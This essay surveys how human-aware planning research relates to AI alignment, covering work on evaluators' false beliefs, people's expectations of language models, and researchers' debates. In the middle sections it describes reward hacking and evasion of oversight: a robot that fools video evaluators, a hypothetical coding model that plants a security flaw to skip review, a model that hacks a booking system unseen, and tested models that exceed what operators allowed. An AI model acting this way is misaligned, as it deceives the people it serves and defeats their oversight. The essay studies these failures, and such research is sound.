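
Many planning methods also assume that an accurate model of the person's beliefs is already available. Expectation alignment, for example, requires an exact description of how the user imagines the world, which the developer of a chatbot with millions of users does not have.

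But alignment researchers have made the same assumption. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study feedback from people who misjudge what an AI did. One of their examples is an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré describe the true value of a behaviour ξ, and the feedback on an observation *o*, as

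G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R(ω)

Here ω is a feature, such as "the ball is grasped", and R(ω) is how much the person values it. The term λ_ω(ξ) is the extent to which the feature is actually present, and ε_ω(o) is the extent to which the person believes it is.

Suppose a video has two features, "grasped" and "only in front", and the evaluator gives 1 point to a video in which the robot only holds its hand in front of the ball. The real features are (0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (1, 0). Ordinary RLHF credits the point to the real features, so the robot learns to hold its hand in front of the ball. A method that accounts for the evaluator's belief credits the point to grasping instead.

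The value of the trick is still unknown, because the evaluator has never knowingly seen it. If a second camera shows the hand from the side and the evaluator gives 0 points, both values are known and the trick is worth 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true values if the combinations of features people believe they see can be added and scaled to produce every combination that can really occur. The feedback can therefore still determine the values if people sometimes overlook a harmful feature, but not if they always do.

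Nobody can list all the features a real evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore show that another model can replace the evaluator's model if its features translate linearly into the evaluator's features and preserve the evaluator's mistakes. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large network. To reproduce the mistakes, a developer could prompt the network to respond as a typical evaluator would, or use an earlier version that might miss the same things. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

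The model in Lang's paper is close to M^R_h, but it covers only what a person thinks the AI has done, not what they think it can do. The paper discusses assistance games, deception and AI help for evaluators as related work, but not human-aware planning. Dragan had co-written an earlier paper with Lang on the same problem. Having to assume a human model did not deter these researchers, because they started with an assumed model and then looked for a way to learn it.

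Researchers can also measure what people believe about a model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such pairs of predictions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's predictions about the other. When predictions did change, the changes followed a pattern that a program could learn, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and newer models.

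People's beliefs about a model matter because people decide what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues describe two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. The first model's user works out its limits, asks only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model's user assumes it can do all three types and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user of the more capable model is worse off.

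Vafa and colleagues found this effect in real models. Larger ones such as GPT-4 did worse when mistakes had serious consequences. Those models are old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. The method works for any language model and needs no domain model. But it records only whether people expect success, not which facts they have wrong, so a robot could not use it to work out that it should mention the rubble on route A.

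### The charge that alignment research sidelines people

*Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022), a position paper at a NeurIPS workshop, argued that most solutions to value alignment "tend to sideline the human or make unrealistic assumptions" about how people interact with machines. It proposed formalising the problem with the framework that planning researchers had developed for explanation.

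The first half of the charge is too strong as a general statement, because the human is one of the two players in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and RLHF depends on people's judgements. Mechergui and Sreedharan later made a more precise charge, that value alignment research overlooks how people's beliefs about the agent distort any information they give it. This was a fair description of the best-known work of the time, though inverse reward design is a partial exception because it allows for a designer who had a different world in mind. Alignment researchers have since taken up part of the problem, as Lang and Forré's paper shows. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also concludes that value alignment is a two-way process of interaction, and calls for research that includes people.

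The second half of the criticism also applies to planning researchers. Tulli and colleagues think studies with people are the most reliable way to tell whether a human-aware system is effective. By that standard, nobody has yet shown that expectation alignment is effective, because its tests used simulated users. Sikes and Sreedharan used a language model as the user because experiments with people would have been too expensive.

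### Honest mistakes and wrong targets

Model reconciliation and expectation alignment both deal with honest misunderstandings, where the robot would do what the person wants, or the person would accept what it does, if each had the right information about the other. Dragan's concern has shifted from misunderstandings to the training objective, because a model like Google's Gemini has now learned what people care about, but, as she says in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, "that's not the optimization target we give it".

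She gives the example of a model that writes code and earns a reward whenever its changes are deployed. It learns to produce changes that people will deploy, including some with faults that reviewers miss. As people come to trust the model, they check less of its work and give it more permissions. The best way to earn the reward may then be to plant a security flaw that lets the model deploy later changes without review. The model can predict that nobody wants this, but its training does not make that prediction part of its goal.

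Developers could try to use what the model has learned by asking it what people want. Dragan calls this promising but shows why it is not yet reliable. When a model was asked whether it would give people a false impression of happiness, its answer was no if it also had to explain the answer, but yes if it could only reply yes or no.

Dragan also gives a reason to worry less about honest mistakes. Unlike a model that knows people would object, a model that wrongly believes it is doing what people want has no motive to hide its actions, so people get chances to correct it, provided it asks for oversight on important decisions. If this is right, alignment researchers have good reason to put less effort into clearing up such misunderstandings.

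Expectation alignment fits this explanation well. Its algorithm assumes that the robot will use the person's answers to satisfy them. A robot trained towards some other target could ask the right questions and still ignore the answers.

A difference in fears does not explain why model reconciliation failed to cross. Kambhampati's group proposed it in 2017, and two years later Dragan and Rohin Shah were still working on how a robot could learn that people care about a vase. The two fields' fears therefore overlapped for at least those two years, when research on side effects crossed but model reconciliation did not.

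The two kinds of failure are also connected. In another of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a restaurant that is full. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation, knows nothing about the hacking and gives a thumbs up. The user has approved because of a false belief about what the model did, and training on that approval rewards hacking. So even a researcher who worries only about wrong targets has a reason to study what people believe about the machine.

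Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests in 2026 found both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 was largely mistaken about what the operators allowed, which shows that models still make honest mistakes even as they improve, and that these mistakes can do damage before anyone corrects them. Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm and mostly carried on, which supports Dragan's claim that a model can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it.

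Dragan says her talk summarizes the arguments she has found most convincing when explaining the risks to executives and other laboratories. The talk is good evidence of what somebody who runs safety research at a major company prioritizes. But her coding scenario is hypothetical, and she does not say that anyone at Google DeepMind considered methods from human-aware planning and rejected them.

### Whether a small field should follow the dominant approach

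In 2020 Tan Zhi Xuan, then working in a computational cognitive science laboratory, gave a talk on the narrow range of philosophical perspectives in alignment research. A written version added that the success of deep learning might have too much influence on what alignment researchers study, although earlier AI research often used logic and classical planning. Rohin Shah disagreed, and the two debated online.

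Shah argued that someone with no other information should pay most attention to the most successful approach. Tan replied that popularity had been a poor guide before, citing expert systems in the 1980s and certain Bayesian methods around 2010. Tan, who had discovered symbolic planning only after starting a doctorate, added that many newcomers went straight into deep learning without learning about the alternatives. Tan also recalled a debate at the 2019 AAAI conference in which most of the audience voted against continuing to focus mainly on machine learning, although most of the conference's papers were about it.

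Shah accepted that researchers follow trends and that this makes deep learning a somewhat worse bet than it looks. But Shah argued that betting on deep learning could still be better than guessing which of a hundred other directions would come next. Shah also thought the right amount of variety depends on a field's size, since a million alignment researchers should certainly spread out but five almost certainly should not. Because alignment research was still small, Shah thought it should study the dominant approach, leave the search for alternatives to the rest of AI research, and be ready to switch.

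Tan expected further progress to come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods, as AlphaGo arguably did by adding a search procedure. Tan therefore thought the safety of purely neural systems was less important. Shah also expected such combinations to be useful, but did not see what new alignment problems they would create, and offered to work on any that others identified.

They also disagreed about how a machine would come to know what people want. Shah expected this knowledge to come from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, as GPT-3 already seemed to show. Developers would then use rewards only to encourage particular kinds of output. Tan thought that talk of rewards obscured the structure of human motivation, such as people's reasons for acting and how one goal serves another. Tan argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning might never properly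 learn what a promise is unless its designers built in something like logical formulas.

Shah's bet has been right so far. Deep learning is still the dominant approach, and in 2026 a language model without tools solved more of a set of planning problems than any of three leading classical planners did. Tan's forecast is harder to judge because the model produced its plans without a symbolic component, but checking them still requires one.

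Dragan's remark about Gemini agrees with Shah's prediction on what humans want. But the fairly small models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested missed about half of a user's unstated goals, and a model cannot learn from pretraining that a particular commander has an old map.

AAAI's alignment track alone published 106 papers in 2026, so Shah's argument from the field's size now supports more variety than it did in 2020. Shah did not say how large the field would have to be before it should spread out.

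This exchange is limited evidence about planning. Shah thought that other alignment researchers might mostly share Tan's picture of the problem, so Shah's reply can't be taken as the field's view. They mainly discussed philosophy and deep learning, with classical planning as one example, and neither mentioned model reconciliation or mental models.

Tan's broader call for pluralism did find some support. Kasirzadeh's *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) describes recent projects on "collective", "democratic" and "pluralistic" alignment, which try to include the perspectives of many different people. Kasirzadeh notes that these papers show little concern with safety. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, Tan discusses AI systems that fill particular roles and respect social norms.

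### Conferences, incentives and benchmarks

Shen and colleagues probably missed model reconciliation in their review of bidirectional alignment because of where they searched. Tulli and colleagues reviewed human-aware AI in the same year. They searched AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI and ICAPS, but not NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and found that model reconciliation was quite a popular way to generate explanations. The two reviews therefore give very different impressions of the idea.

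Jessica Hullman describes a similar division between machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology and how to design it for them. In a post on a statistics blog, she writes that many HCI researchers feel that alignment researchers are reinventing their work. She thinks HCI could help a good deal, mainly by questioning the objective itself, like a statistician who tells a client to collect different data when the client only wanted a cleverer analysis. Machine learning researchers may instead expect advice on a narrow task, such as how to collect ratings for RLHF, which they can often manage alone.

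Hullman sees little incentive for the average machine learning researcher to collaborate with HCI researchers, because collaboration between such different fields is slow and machine learning moves fast. She concludes that outsiders who want to change a field have to learn it well enough to show what they can add, and suggests that HCI researchers might have to become machine learning researchers for a time. She was spending much of her own time reading machine learning papers.

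One reader replied from the alignment side that the user interface is only one of many places where an advanced AI system could fail. If a system contained a component with a harmful goal and could manipulate people to achieve it, better interface design would probably not help. Hullman answered that HCI aims to bring users' needs into every step of development, not just the interface. Another reader pointed out that large companies in regulated industries have growing incentives to check for harm, including harm from how a system communicates uncertainty.

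Her account is one researcher's testimony about a different field, and no survey or count of papers backs it. But the mechanism she describes is plausible, and planning researchers' experience partly matches it. Kambhampati's group tested widely used language models, built a benchmark for them and presented its criticism of reasoning traces at ICML. That gave both sides the same models to argue about. Sikes and Sreedharan, by contrast, knew of no earlier work on their exact problem, so they had to create their own test problems and choose their own measures. They list a benchmark among their future plans.

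Research on side effects also fits, since the authors of the query method had close links to alignment research.

Publishing at a deep learning conference is not enough to make an idea cross. Concept-based explanations appeared at ICLR, but interpretability teams at AI companies still mostly work without domain models. Moving people between fields does not guarantee that their ideas will follow either. Sreedharan helped run AAAI's alignment track in 2026, but no paper in the track had planning in its title.

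### Shared words and separate vocabularies

"Legibility" means different things in the two fields, but confusion between the meanings probably did not keep the older idea out of alignment research, because OpenAI's researchers cited Dragan's definition before using a different one. Model reconciliation has no competing meaning in alignment research, and alignment researchers have still hardly used it.

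Different names for similar things may be the greater obstacle. What planning researchers call a mental model is close to Lang and Forré's "human belief model" and to the beliefs behind Vafa and colleagues' "human generalization function". A search for one of these terms could easily miss the others. Tulli and colleagues list several more labels that a newcomer might find bewildering:

- "Human-centred AI" concentrates on the user's experience.
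- "Human-compatible AI" concerns problems of safety and ethics.
- "Human-in-the-loop AI" now often means that people help a system to learn.
- "Human-aware AI" requires designers to consider a model of the people a system will deal with.

They note that some of these terms have become the preferred name within a particular research community. Their search terms included both "compatible" and "aware", so their choice of conferences probably excluded more alignment research than their choice of words did.

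"Alignment" has several meanings too, which explains part of the disagreement between Tan and Shah. Tan was concerned with how researchers understand values and rationality. Shah used the word for a general method of building systems that do a particular task as people intended, and left the choice of tasks to markets, governments and public pressure. Mechergui and Sreedharan's work on goals fits Shah's definition closely. They study what a user meant by an instruction, treat the development of moral agents as a separate problem, and take no position on which goals people should have.
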